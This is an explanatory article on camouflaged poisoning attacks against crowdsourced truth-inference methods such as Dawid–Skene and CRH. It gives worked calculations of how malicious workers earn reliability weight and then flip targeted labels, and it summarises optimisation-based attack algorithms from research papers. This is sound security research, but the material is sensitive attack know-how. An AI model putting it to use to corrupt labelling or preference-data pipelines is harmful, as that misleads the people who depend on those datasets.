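# Camouflaged poisoning attacks on reliability-weighted truth inference

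## How do systems decide which workers to trust?

Truth inference, also called truth discovery, is the estimation of correct answers from several workers' conflicting answers, usually without known true answers to check against. Companies use it to build labeled datasets for machine learning, and navigation apps such as Waze use it to map traffic from drivers' reports. AI developers collect human preferences from similar crowds. Many of the methods give each worker a reliability weight, so that workers who appear accurate count for more. In a camouflaged attack, or disguised attack, malicious workers answer some items honestly to gain weight and use that weight to corrupt the results on other items. How much weight they gain depends on how the system calculates it, which is fairly simple arithmetic.

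### Several answers per item

A company might want to label 600 bird photographs as owl, falcon or parrot. If only one worker sees each photograph, a mistake goes straight into the dataset, whether the worker was tired or couldn't recognize a falcon. So the company pays several workers to label the same photograph. Amazon's labeling service, SageMaker Ground Truth, assigns three workers per image by default, according to its documentation, AWS's *Enhanced data labeling*. At that setting, 600 photographs make 1,800 tasks.

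A dataset's redundancy is the average number of workers who answer each item, and it varies a lot between datasets. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses one dataset of 8,315 product comparisons with a redundancy of 3 and another of 1,000 tweets with a redundancy of 20.

The simplest way to combine the answers is majority voting, which gives every worker one equal vote per item. If three workers say owl, owl and falcon, the label is owl. If workers choose between two labels and each is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. Adding only a second worker doesn't improve accuracy, because when the two disagree, the tie has to be broken at random.

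Majority voting goes wrong when workers differ in skill. AWS's *Use the wisdom of crowds with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* gives an example in which two workers who are each right 60% of the time vote owl, and one who is right 80% of the time votes falcon. The probability of owl is then 0.36 and that of falcon is 0.64, so falcon should win despite having fewer votes. In practice, the benefit of estimating skill can be small. On a test set of 302 bird photographs, AWS got 273 right with a method that does so and 272 with majority voting. The company expects a larger difference where the items are hard and the workers vary in skill.

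### What a vote is worth

Suppose for a moment that somebody knows how accurate each worker is. An item has the true label 1 or 0, both equally likely beforehand, and a worker of accuracy p is right with probability p in either case. If the workers err independently, the probability of the answers they gave, supposing the truth is 1, is a product: p for each worker who answered 1, and 1 − p for each who answered 0. Supposing the truth is 0, the two factors change places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds in favor of 1:

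odds = (product of p/(1 − p) over workers who answered 1) × (product of (1 − p)/p over workers who answered 0)

The logarithm turns the products into a sum. Each worker who answered 1 adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to it, each worker who answered 0 subtracts the same quantity, and the better guess is 1 if the total is positive. So the right weight for a worker is the log-odds of being correct:

weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

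*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these conditions.

A worker with 50% accuracy is guessing and gets a weight of 0. The weight is 0.41 at 60%, 1.39 at 80%, and 4.60 at 99%, which is enough to outvote eleven workers at 60%. The two owl voters above have a combined weight of 0.81, so falcon wins with 1.39, as in the AWS result. Below 50% the weight is negative, because a vote from a worker who is usually wrong is evidence for the other answer. At 100% the weight is infinite, which matters when accuracies are estimated, because a worker with a short record and no errors has an estimated accuracy of 100%. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyze a weight that stays finite, the estimated accuracy minus one half.

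If all workers are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule is majority voting. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which combines the answers of several language models, proves both results again for this newer kind of worker.

### Agreement stands in for accuracy

In practice, nobody knows how accurate each worker is, and checking would require the very answers the system lacks. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) find that nearly all truth inference methods handle this with a circular principle. Workers who often give the accepted answer receive a high weight, and the accepted answer is the one that highly weighted workers support. The computation starts with equal weights, estimates the answers, updates the weights from those answers, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

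Their survey illustrates it with three sources that list the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of the three say Barack Obama was born in Kenya, so majority voting returns Kenya. The third says Hawaii, and because it agrees with the consensus on most of the other politicians, it gets enough weight for the weighted vote to return Hawaii. Weighting is attractive mainly because it lets a few reliable workers outvote a larger number of unreliable ones. But the weight measures agreement with the consensus, which a worker can produce on purpose.

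### The Dawid–Skene model

The classic version is older than crowdsourcing. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, set out to estimate the error rates of people who fill in patient records when the patient's true response is not available. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, describe the model for items with two possible labels. In one of their datasets, 64 workers gave 17,729 labels to 2,134 photographs, judging whether the smile in each showed real enjoyment (1) or not (0).

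Each worker has two accuracy parameters. α is the probability that the worker answers 1 when the true label is 1, and β is the probability that the worker answers 0 when the true label is 0. The share of items whose true label is 1 is π. These parameters and the true labels are all unknown, so the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the parameters.

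The E-step holds the parameters fixed and computes, for each item, the probability ω that its true label is 1:

ω = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

Here A is the probability of the item's answers if the true label is 1, which is the product of α for each worker who answered 1 and 1 − α for each worker who answered 0. B is the probability of those same answers if the true label is 0, which is the product of 1 − β for each worker who answered 1 and β for each worker who answered 0.

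The M-step holds the ω values fixed and recomputes the parameters. With x for the worker's answer, and the sums running over the items that the worker labeled:

α = Σ ωx / Σ ω

β = Σ (1 − ω)(1 − x) / Σ (1 − ω)

A worker's α is the fraction of probable 1s that the worker called 1, and β is the fraction of probable 0s that the worker called 0. The new π is the average of ω over all items. The two steps repeat until the values converge, and then every item with ω above 0.5 gets the label 1.

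An answer of 1 moves an item's log-odds by ln(α/(1 − β)), which reduces to the log-odds weight ln(p/(1 − p)) when α and β both equal p. Having two parameters helps the system discount lazy workers. Someone who clicks "real smile" on every photograph has α = 1 and β = 0, and ln(1/1) is 0, so those clicks don't change the log-odds. With a single accuracy figure, the same person would look skilled on any dataset where most smiles are real.

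The model is widely used. Ground Truth uses a variant of it to combine image and text labels, and Toloka's *DawidSkene* documents an implementation in the Crowd-Kit library. Ground Truth closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* gave September 30, 2026 as the closing date of Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where researchers gathered the smile and tweet labels.

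### CRH, and one round by hand

CRH (Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data) reaches its weights without a probability model of the workers. Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*, look for the answers and weights that make the total weighted deviation between workers and answers as small as possible. Left alone, that problem has a silly solution, with weights of minus infinity, so they require the values of exp(−w) to add up to 1 across workers. Two update steps follow. The first is a weighted average of the answers to an item:

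estimate = Σ wx / Σ w

The second sets each worker's weight:

w = ln(total deviation of all workers / the worker's own deviation)

The logarithm comes from the constraint that the values of t = exp(−w) add up to 1, where w is a worker's weight. If D is the worker's deviation, the problem is to minimize the sum of −D ln t under that constraint. At the minimum, each worker's t is their share of the total deviation, so their weight is the negative logarithm of that share.

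Here are three workers and four photographs.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | owl | falcon | parrot | falcon |
| Worker B | owl | falcon | owl | owl |
| Worker C | owl | owl | parrot | parrot |

With equal weights, the estimate for each photograph is the share of votes each label receives. In photo 1, owl receives every vote. In photo 2, falcon receives two-thirds and owl one-third, and in photo 3, parrot receives two-thirds and owl one-third. Photo 4 is a three-way tie, which majority voting can only break at random.

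Next, we calculate how far each worker's answers deviate from the vote shares. An answer counts as 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the others, and its deviation is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and the vote shares. Nobody deviates on photo 1. On photos 2 and 3, each worker in the majority deviates by 2/9 and the dissenter by 8/9. On photo 4, everyone deviates by 6/9. The deviations add up to 10/9 for A and 16/9 each for B and C, a total of 42/9. The weights are therefore ln(42/10) = 1.44 for A and ln(42/16) = 0.97 each for B and C.

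The system then takes the weighted average again. On photo 4, falcon gets 1.44 out of 3.37, or 43%, and owl and parrot get 29% each, so the label is falcon. Everyone disagreed on this photo, and A's answer wins because A was on the winning side of both split votes.

Further rounds widen the gap, because the estimates move toward A's answers and A's deviation shrinks. The weights settle at about 3.0 for A and 0.74 each for B and C, so A counts for twice as much as the other two together. No one checked whether A was right about photo 4. If A had chosen to lie about that photo, the system would have accepted the lie because of A's good record.

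Four items are far too few for a fair estimate. In the product and tweet datasets, the average worker answered 141 and 235 items respectively. Crowd size also affects how much the weights differ. Among 100 workers, one with average deviation has a weight of ln 100, or 4.6, and one with half that deviation has a weight of 5.3, only 15% more. With the total deviation in the numerator, CRH in a large crowd is therefore not far from majority voting. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues used the largest single worker's deviation as the numerator instead, to spread the weights out. They also suggest dividing each worker's deviation by the number of items that worker answered when those numbers differ much, because otherwise workers who answer few items appear more reliable for that reason alone.

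### What the formulas take for granted

All these methods describe a worker with one or two numbers that hold for every item. In their survey, Li and colleagues call this the source consistency assumption and consider it reasonable in many applications. It probably holds roughly for ordinary workers, since someone who can identify birds one day can also do it the next. Dawid–Skene relaxes the assumption a little by letting accuracy depend on the true label, but a worker still has the same α or β for any two photographs with the same true label. If a worker is right on 95 items and lies on five, the formula uses an accuracy of 95% for all of them, including the five lies.

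The second assumption is that workers make their mistakes independently. Berend and Kontorovich call it the only truly restrictive assumption in their setting. They use it to prove that the weighted vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p − ½) ln(p/(1 − p)) over the workers and p is each worker's accuracy. For twenty workers who are each right 80% of the time, the bound is under 1.6%. It doesn't apply if one person controls all twenty accounts, because there is really only one worker.

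Finally, most workers have to be honest. The computation usually starts from equal weights, so the first consensus is the majority's, and later rounds build on it. In the Dawid–Skene model, if the inferred labels 0 and 1 are swapped for every item and every accurate worker is treated as equally inaccurate, the model fits the data exactly as well as before. The answers alone therefore can't distinguish a truthful majority from a lying one, and the model treats the majority as truthful because of where the computation starts. This assumption can fail even without an attacker. The survey mentions an information-extraction task in which only one or two of 18 systems produced 62% of the true responses.

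### The attacker

A careless worker's errors fall more or less at random across tasks, while a malicious worker chooses which tasks to answer wrongly and may coordinate with others.

Most research on these attacks assumes the same threat model. An attacker creates or recruits a few workers and dictates all their answers. If one person controls several of these accounts, they are called Sybil workers. The attacker cannot change honest workers' answers, and the platform cannot tell the two groups apart when it combines the labels. Disguise matters because the malicious workers are a minority. An attacker with enough accounts could win a vote without it. In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao and colleagues vary the malicious share from 3% to 27%.

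In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to spoil as many items as possible to make the whole dataset useless. In a targeted attack, the attacker goes after a chosen subset, such as the reports about a road they want to themselves. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a narrower version of the targeted attack, in which the attacker also picks the false answer. This choice exists only when there are more than two possible labels, as when a photograph of an owl could be mislabeled as a falcon or a parrot.

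Attackers also differ in how much they know. Tahmasebian and colleagues call an attack black-box if the malicious workers know only the tasks assigned to them, white-box if they know the aggregation method and everyone else's answers, and gray-box if their knowledge falls in between. Both papers by Miao and colleagues assume full knowledge in their main analysis to measure the worst case, and suggest that an attacker might get it by eavesdropping on the traffic between workers and server.

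Having every malicious worker give the wrong answer every time may well be the best attack on majority voting, since each false vote counts in full. The same attack tends to fail against Dawid–Skene because, as Miao and colleagues point out, workers who always disagree with the rest end up with very low estimated reliability, so their votes hardly matter.

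## When does a good record give an attacker more power than an equal vote?

Majority voting counts every worker's answer equally, but under reliability weighting, a false answer's influence depends on how accurate the attacker appears relative to the honest workers. This influence is easy to calculate from the log-odds weights ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is a worker's estimated accuracy.

### One attacker against four honest workers

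Suppose honest workers are 70% accurate, so each has a weight of 0.85. An attacker has done well enough on other items to have an estimated accuracy of 98% and a weight of 3.89, equal to that of about 4.6 honest workers. The attacker now lies about an item with two possible labels, and four honest workers all answer it correctly. Their weights add up to 3.39, less than the attacker's 3.89, so the system accepts the lie. Under majority voting, the attacker would have lost 4 to 1.

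The wrong label leads by only 0.50 in log-odds, a probability of 62%, and a fifth honest worker would reverse the result. But this case, in which all four honest workers are right, is the hardest for the attacker. Four workers who are each right 70% of the time are all right on only 24% of items, and on the rest their mistakes add support for the wrong label. Over all the ways the four might answer, the wrong label wins on 35% of items under majority voting and on every item under weighting.

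The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies, always with one attacker and four honest workers.

| Attacker's estimated accuracy | Honest workers' accuracy | Honest votes the attacker is worth | Lie wins under weighting | Lie wins under majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 70% | 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| 90% | 70% | 2.6 | 76% | 35% |
| 70% | 70% | 1.0 | 35% | 35% |
| 98% | 95% | 1.3 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

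At 90%, the attacker can overturn two unanimous honest workers but not three. At 70%, the attacker's weight is the same as everyone else's, so the advantage disappears. In the last row, the attacker's record is as good as in the first, but the honest workers each have a weight of 2.94. The attacker can outvote one of them but not two, and with four honest workers on the item, the extra third of a vote doesn't change any outcome.

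So the attacker's advantage depends on the gap between their record and the crowd's. An attacker of ordinary skill can't gain an advantage just by working honestly for a while, because honest work would earn them 70% too. They have to be better at the task than the others, or find out what the others answered and copy it. Tasks that are hard for most workers and easy for a few are probably the most exposed.

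### Flipped items improve the attacker's record

In the example, the attacker's weight was fixed, but a real system keeps recalculating weights from the labels it infers. Once an item flips to the false label, the attacker's lie counts as a correct answer and the honest workers' correct answers count as mistakes. Partial success also helps the attacker: if the system gives the false label a probability of 62%, the attacker gets credit for 0.62 of a correct answer and each honest worker gets credit for 0.38.

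This can set off a chain reaction. Suppose the attacker answers 100 items, agreeing with the consensus on 90 and lying about the other ten. Of these ten targets, five have two honest answers each, three have three each, and two have four each. All the honest answers are correct. For simplicity, the system picks one label per item in each round, and the honest workers keep their weight of 0.85 because they have answered many other items.

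1. The system starts with equal votes, and the attacker loses on all ten targets. This leaves a record of 90% and a weight of 2.20.
2. Two honest workers have a combined weight of 1.69, so the five targets with two honest answers flip. The attacker now appears to be right on 95 items, and the weight rises to 2.94.
3. Three honest workers have 2.54, so the next three targets flip. The record is now 98% and the weight 3.89.
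4. Four honest workers have 3.39, so the last two flip as well. The attacker has lied ten times and has a perfect record.

Majority voting would have rejected all ten lies. But the reaction starts only if the attacker's initial weight is enough to flip at least one target. If every target had three honest answers, the initial weight of 2.20 would flip none of them, and the attacker's record would stay at 90%. The attack would also fail if the attacker lied about 20 items instead of ten, because a record of 80% gives a weight of 1.39, which can't outvote even two honest workers.

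The feedback also makes the system's reliability scores useless as evidence about the attack. The system counts the attacker's lies as errors only if the attack fails. If it succeeds, the attacker's score rises and the honest workers' scores fall.

### Eight methods under attack

Tahmasebian and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, attacking eight truth inference methods on the product and tweet datasets. The honest workers in both datasets were about 80% accurate on average. The researchers left the honest answers unchanged and added malicious workers, up to 60% of the total.

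Three of the eight methods tested are forms of majority voting. One is plain majority voting, and the other two, MV-Soft and MV-Hard, penalize workers based on how they voted on disputed items. The next four are CRH, listed as PM, Dawid–Skene, its close relative BCC (Bayesian Classifier Combination), and KOS (Karger, Oh and Shah), which uses one reliability figure per worker. The eighth, LAA-S, is a neural network that compresses all the answers to an item into one label and is trained to reconstruct the answers from it.

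In the simple attacks, which the researchers call heuristic, black-box attackers follow a fixed rule. An untargeted attacker either always lies or tells the truth with probability γ, the disguise parameter. A targeted attacker lies about every target and answers everything else correctly. In the optimized attacks, white-box attackers search for the labels that do the most damage, using a method described in the next section.

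Tahmasebian and colleagues measured damage as lost accuracy against the true labels. Miao and colleagues had used the change rate, the share of items whose aggregated label differs before and after the attack. An attack sometimes corrects a wrong label, and the change rate counts this as a success for the attacker.

### Attackers who always lie

Reliability weighting helped against attackers who lied on every item. The accuracy of majority voting fell almost in a straight line as attackers joined, while Dawid–Skene, BCC, KOS and CRH lost little accuracy while the attackers were few. Tahmasebian and colleagues summarize each method by the area under its accuracy curve for attacker shares from 0 to 50%. On the product data, Dawid–Skene scored 42.9, the best of the eight methods, and majority voting scored 34.8. On the tweets, where each item had 20 honest answers, Dawid–Skene scored 34.0 and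 majority voting 32.9, and no method was clearly best.

Once attackers made up 40% to 50% of the workers, the accuracy of the weighted methods fell to zero, because the methods then rated the attackers as the reliable workers.

Other experiments show the same benefit. When Miao and colleagues had 27% of the workers contradict the consensus on every item in the smile photographs, Dawid–Skene's labels barely changed. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which deals with human ratings of AI systems, simulated adversarial annotators and found that majority voting's error rose sharply, while Dawid–Skene had the lowest error of the methods compared. A platform operator who worries mainly about bots, vandals and random clickers has good reason to use weights.

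### The best level of disguise

Tahmasebian and colleagues let the untargeted attackers disguise themselves by telling the truth some of the time. Under majority voting, any disguise raised accuracy, since each true answer is one more vote for the right label. Under the more robust methods, a little disguise lowered accuracy and more disguise raised it again. Beyond a disguise level of γ = 0.7, accuracy rose for every method. The best level for the attacker varied a lot between methods and settings, so an attacker who doesn't know the system may have trouble finding it.

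The researchers' explanation is that slight disguise keeps the methods from identifying the attackers, until the true answers outweigh the lies. The log-odds rule gives the same shape. If an attacker tells the truth at random on a share γ of items, and the system estimates this share correctly, the attacker's weight is ln(γ/(1 − γ)). The vote supports the true label with probability γ and opposes it with probability 1 − γ, so its average contribution to the true label is:

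contribution = (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ))

Under weighted voting, the average contribution is zero at γ = 0.5 and positive everywhere else. It is 0.83 at both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, because a negative weight reverses the vote of a worker who is wrong 80% of the time, making it as informative as the vote of one who is right 80% of the time. If the system has measured a random liar's reliability correctly, the liar can do no worse than contribute nothing. Under majority voting, the average contribution is 2γ − 1, which is negative below γ = 0.5 and rises steadily with γ, as in the experiment.

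The calculation also shows why an attacker would rather choose targets than lie at random. Two attackers who are each right on 90% of items both have a weight of 2.20. The one who lies at random adds an average of 1.76 to the true label on any item. The one who lies only about targets subtracts 2.20 from the true label on every target and adds 2.20 on the other items. The system's estimate of 90% is correct for both. In the experiments, Dawid–Skene and BCC estimated the reliability of disguised workers accurately at every level of disguise, but they were the two worst methods on targeted items.

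### What happened to the targets

In the targeted test with simple attackers, 20% of the product comparisons and 10% of the tweets were targets. As more attackers joined, overall accuracy generally rose while accuracy on the targets fell. The attackers answered all the non-target items correctly, which corrected many of the honest workers' mistakes. A platform's overall accuracy can therefore be higher during an attack than before it. If 10% of the items are targets and accuracy on them drops by 20 points, a gain of 2.3 points on the remaining items is enough to offset the loss.

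Tahmasebian and colleagues found that Dawid–Skene and BCC lost the most accuracy on the targets, while LAA-S and MV-Soft lost the least. Plain majority voting fell in between, and was less robust than MV-Soft under every attack. Since the malicious answers were the same for every method, the difference between majority voting and Dawid–Skene comes from how each method combined the answers.

The results don't show that weighting in general makes targeted attacks worse. MV-Soft also scores its workers, and it beat equal votes. It scores them only on items where the answers conflict, so an attacker can't raise their score by agreeing with a unanimous crowd. The ranking also doesn't show that a good record was worth close to 4.6 honest votes. Attackers who lied on 10% of the tweets and were right about the rest had a true accuracy of 90%, against 80% for honest workers, which makes each attacker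 worth about 1.6 honest votes. On the product data, attackers lied on 20% of the items, and their true accuracy was about the same as everyone else's. Much of the extra damage under Dawid–Skene probably came from feedback after the first items flipped.

The attack also became weaker when it had too many targets. As the share of targets grew, overall accuracy fell at first, but accuracy under Dawid–Skene and BCC rose again once the share was large enough, because the attackers were spreading their effort over more items and telling so many lies that they were easier to recognize. With only three honest answers per item, the product data remained vulnerable even when a large share of the items were targets.

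In the untargeted test, the optimized attack reduced every method's accuracy to zero with far fewer attackers than the simple one, and LAA-S did only slightly better than the other methods. For targeted attacks, Tahmasebian and colleagues report that the simple version worked better with few attackers and the optimized version with many. This comparison is rough because the optimized attackers targeted only 1% of the product comparisons and 0.5% of the tweets (five tweets), a twentieth of the share targeted in the simple attack.

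### The same attack on both methods

*Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives better numbers for the size of the difference between weighted and equal votes. It studies untargeted attacks in which the attackers choose which items to answer as well as what to answer. The researchers computed one attack to do the most damage to Dawid–Skene and another to do the most damage to majority voting, then tried each attack on both methods. They used the product and tweet data and two smaller datasets. In one of the smaller datasets, workers judged the order of two events, and in the other, they judged whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the share of correctly labeled items that became wrong.

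| Dataset | Attack built for Dawid–Skene: damage to Dawid–Skene | Same attack: damage to majority voting | Attack built for majority voting: damage to Dawid–Skene | Same attack: damage to majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 26.7% | 22.0% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 31.0% | 19.4% | 0.4% | 26.0% |
| Tweets | 14.1% | 8.6% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Products | 93.5% | 47.3% | 5.8% | 54.5% |

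The attack built for Dawid–Skene did more damage to Dawid–Skene than to majority voting on all four datasets, and about twice as much on the product data. So an attacker who accounts for reliability scores can benefit from them. The attack built for majority voting hardly affected Dawid–Skene, which again supports weighting by reliability.

Whether a platform is better off with weights then depends on which attacker it expects. If the attacker knows the method and prepares for it, the methods should be compared under the attacks built for each. In that comparison, Dawid–Skene did worse than majority voting on three of the datasets, though by less than three points on the tweets. It did better on the fourth, where it lost 26.7% of its correct labels and majority voting lost 38.3%. Equal votes alone don't protect a platform, since majority voting lost between 11% and 55% of its correct labels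 to an attack built for it.

The number of attackers in this experiment is a little misleading. Each dataset had only five malicious accounts, between 3% and 6% of the workers, but each account answered half of the items. On the product data, they gave about 20,800 answers, compared with 24,945 honest ones. That is about 45% of the data, so the 93.5% figure shouldn't be taken as typical of what a small minority can do. On the tweets they supplied 11%, which is closer to the situation most researchers have in mind.

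### When weighting helps and when it harms

Honest workers can cause the same failure as attackers. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares Dawid–Skene with majority voting on two hypothetical crowds. In the first, most workers are spammers and a few are experts. Majority voting does badly because the spammers outnumber the experts, while Dawid–Skene identifies the experts and follows them. In the second, some workers are experts in only one type of item. Dawid–Skene gives them most of the weight on both types, so it does worse than majority voting on the type they are bad at. A camouflaged attacker is an extreme case of these partial experts, except that the attacker chooses which items make up the bad type.

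Majority voting can work quite well when most workers are accurate and about equally so, according to *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023), but neither crowd meets that condition. A simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) shows that weights may add little when there are no adversaries. With five expert annotators, seven mediocre ones and no adversaries, three answers per item gave 85.4% accuracy under both majority voting and a rule with one weight per worker, while Dawid–Skene reached 88.7%. Its lead over majority voting grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points in a population that included adversaries and produced more false negatives than false positives, because Dawid–Skene estimates a separate error rate for each class.

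A platform whose workers are fairly similar in skill loses little accuracy by counting votes equally, and doing so denies a camouflaged attacker the benefit of a good record. Equal votes lose much more accuracy when workers vary a lot in skill or many of them are spammers. Reliability weights are most dangerous when the honest workers are mediocre, the targeted items are a small share of the total, and each targeted item has few honest answers.

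Collecting more answers per item helps protect both equal and reliability-weighted voting. In synthetic data with 20% attackers, Tahmasebian and colleagues found that this redundancy made it harder for attackers to lower accuracy, while the number of items each worker answered made no significant difference. A longer record improves the system's estimate of a worker's average accuracy, which a camouflaged attacker isn't trying to hide.

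Redundancy still gives less protection under weighting. Suppose a tweet has 20 answers from honest workers who are each 80% accurate. On average, 16 are right and four are wrong, so the truth leads by 12 votes, and an attacker needs 13 accounts to overturn it under majority voting. Under weighting, each honest vote has a weight of 1.39, so the lead is 16.6, and five accounts with an estimated accuracy of 98% can overturn it. If their estimated accuracy were 80%, the attacker would need 13 again.

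## How is the most damaging disguised attack computed?

An attacker with a few accounts has to choose an answer for every item those accounts will label. Each answer counts as a vote on its own item and also changes the account's weight on all the others. A lie that has no chance of succeeding on one item can lower that weight enough to make a lie on another item fail, so the attacker can't choose the answers one at a time. Three papers treat the whole set of answers as a single optimization problem and compute an approximate solution, each for a different kind of truth inference.

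### A problem with another problem inside it

Sometimes the result of a decision depends on how someone else responds. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) gives the example of a government that wants farmers to use less fertilizer. It can pay an incentive to farmers who keep their use within a certain range, and the farmers then use whatever amount earns them the most. To judge an incentive, the government must first work out how much fertilizer the farmers would use, which is itself an optimization problem.

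This is bilevel optimization. The side that moves first is the leader and the side that responds is the follower. In symbols, the leader's problem is:

maximize F(x, y) over x, where y is the value that minimizes f(x, y)

Here x is the leader's decision, y is the follower's response, and F and f are their respective goals. In a poisoning attack, x is the set of answers from the malicious workers and F is the damage. The follower is the aggregation method, which runs its usual fitting procedure on all workers' answers. Its response y is the inferred labels and the worker weights. For CRH, f is the total weighted deviation. For Dawid–Skene, f is the negative log-likelihood, which is smallest when the model fits the answers best.

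The attacker cannot try every possible set of labels. An account that gives each of 250 items one of two labels can do so in 2²⁵⁰ ways, or about 10⁷⁵, and the attacker would have to run the aggregation method once for each. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, as Pujara and Sinha note, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently.

The practical alternative is to start somewhere and keep moving uphill. Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Learning*, describe how this works when the follower has exactly one best response y(x) to every x. The damage F(x, y(x)) then depends on x alone, and the chain rule gives its slope:

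slope = ∂F/∂x + (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dx)

The first term is the direct effect of changing x while the follower's response stays the same. The second is the effect of x on the response, which is harder to compute because dy/dx usually requires second derivatives of f. All three attacks reduce computation by leaving out the part of dy/dx that describes how the worker weights respond, even though the attacks rely on reputation.

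### Attacking Dawid–Skene

In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao and colleagues give the attacker this goal:

F = (number of items whose label flips) + λ × Σ (α + β)

The sum runs over the malicious workers, and α and β are the accuracies that Dawid–Skene estimates for them. The second term rewards disguise, since a worker with high estimated accuracy is hard to detect. The weight λ sets the value of disguise relative to flipped items. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, two malicious workers can add at most 4 through this term, as much as flipping four items, because α + β is at most 2 per worker.

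This F has no useful slope because the number of flipped items changes only in whole numbers and each malicious label is either 0 or 1. Miao and colleagues replace both with continuous versions.

For the count, let ω₀ be the probability that an item's label is 1 before the attack, and ω the probability afterward. The label flips if the two lie on opposite sides of 0.5. Instead of counting a flip as 1 and anything else as 0, Miao and colleagues give each item the value:

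1 / (1 + exp(θ(ω₀ − 0.5)(ω − 0.5)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and θ sets its steepness. They use θ = 100. For an item whose label was almost certainly 1 before the attack, the value is 0.007 if the attack lowers the probability of 1 to 60%, 0.5 at 50%, and 0.993 at 40%. The sigmoid stays close to the true count, but its slope is never zero.

As for the labels, each malicious label may take any value from 0 to 1 during the search, which represents the probability that the worker answers 1. The search then goes as follows:

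1. Round the malicious labels to 0 or 1 and run the EM algorithm on all the labels. This gives every item's ω and every worker's α and β.
2. Hold the workers' α and β fixed, compute the slope of the smoothed goal for each malicious label, and move the label a small step uphill. If it leaves the range from 0 to 1, put it back at the nearer end. This is projected gradient ascent.
3. Repeat both steps until the labels hardly change. Round them one last time and submit them.

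On an item that hasn't flipped yet, the flip term of F favors a lie and the reputation term favors agreement. The formulas give the strength of each term. For example, suppose a malicious worker labels 277 smile photographs, the average for that dataset, with equal numbers of real and other smiles. The worker's α and β are both 0.9, and before the attack the system was nearly certain that a particular photograph shows a real smile.

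If the probability of a real smile is currently 60%, the pull toward lying is about 240 times as strong as the pull toward honesty. At 70% the two are nearly equal. At 80% the pull toward honesty is about 400 times as strong, because the flip term's sigmoid is almost flat there. So the worker lies about photographs that are close to flipping and agrees with the consensus on the rest. A small λ can still produce this split, because the reputation term has almost nothing to outweigh on settled items.

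The reputation term (the λ term) also partly makes up for an effect the slope leaves out. Suppose an attacker has agreed with the consensus on 90 of 100 items, then replaces one lie that has no chance of succeeding with the honest answer. Agreement rises to 91%, and the log-odds weight rises from 2.20 to 2.31, which gives the attacker's other lies more influence. A slope computed with fixed weights omits this benefit, but the λ term still rewards the honest answer, so the search tends to move in the right direction.

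### Attacking CRH

*Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems*, the other paper by Miao and colleagues, attacks CRH on questions that can have more than two answers. The untargeted version, which they call the availability attack, maximizes the number of items whose final answer changes. The targeted version maximizes the number of target items that end up with the attacker's chosen false answer.

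Against CRH, malicious workers do better to vote with the majority on items they can't flip than to support the runner-up on every item, which is the obvious untargeted strategy against majority voting. Miao and colleagues illustrate this with an item on which the leading answer has 100 votes and the runner-up has 2, too large a lead for a few malicious workers to overturn. If they vote for the runner-up on this and similar items, CRH gives them low weights and they may fail on every item. Voting with the 100 instead gives them more weight on items where the vote is close.

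The computation resembles the one for Dawid–Skene. On each item, the malicious workers choose between the leading answer and one rival, which is the runner-up in the untargeted attack and the attacker's chosen answer in the targeted one. The gap is the leading answer's share of the weighted vote minus the rival's share, and each item has the value:

1 / (1 + exp(θ × gap before the attack × gap after the attack))

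The search represents each malicious answer as a list of probabilities, one for each candidate answer. Penalty terms keep every probability between 0 and 1, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps their sum at 1. The search alternates between running CRH and adjusting the probabilities to increase the attack's objective. At the end, each malicious worker submits the answer with the highest probability.

In the targeted version, the malicious workers answer only target items, so they can appear reliable only by giving up attacking some of them. Tahmasebian and colleagues' simple attackers instead built a reputation for reliability on the other items.

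The slope is again calculated with the weights held fixed. If a malicious worker has weight w, moving that worker's full vote to an answer raises the answer's share by w divided by the total weight on the item. The formula gives zero for every other item, but in reality the vote also changes w, which affects the result on every item the worker has answered.

In this attack, F has no reputation term to compensate, so its slope never pushes a malicious worker toward agreeing with the majority. In the algorithm, the disguise seems to come mostly from the starting point, although Miao and colleagues attribute it to CRH being a constraint in the problem. The malicious answers start equal to the honest consensus, and the search moves them only where the slope is appreciable. The slope of an item's value with respect to the gap is about 1 when the vote is split 52% to 48%, but about 10⁻³⁸ when it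 is 100 votes to 2. In the second case, the answer stays where it started and the worker agrees with the majority.

When CRH runs again, this agreement leads to a higher weight. The malicious votes then narrow the gap on close items by more than before, and the next uphill steps on those items are larger. The attack therefore benefits from a good reputation only through repeated rounds.

### Attacking numerical estimates

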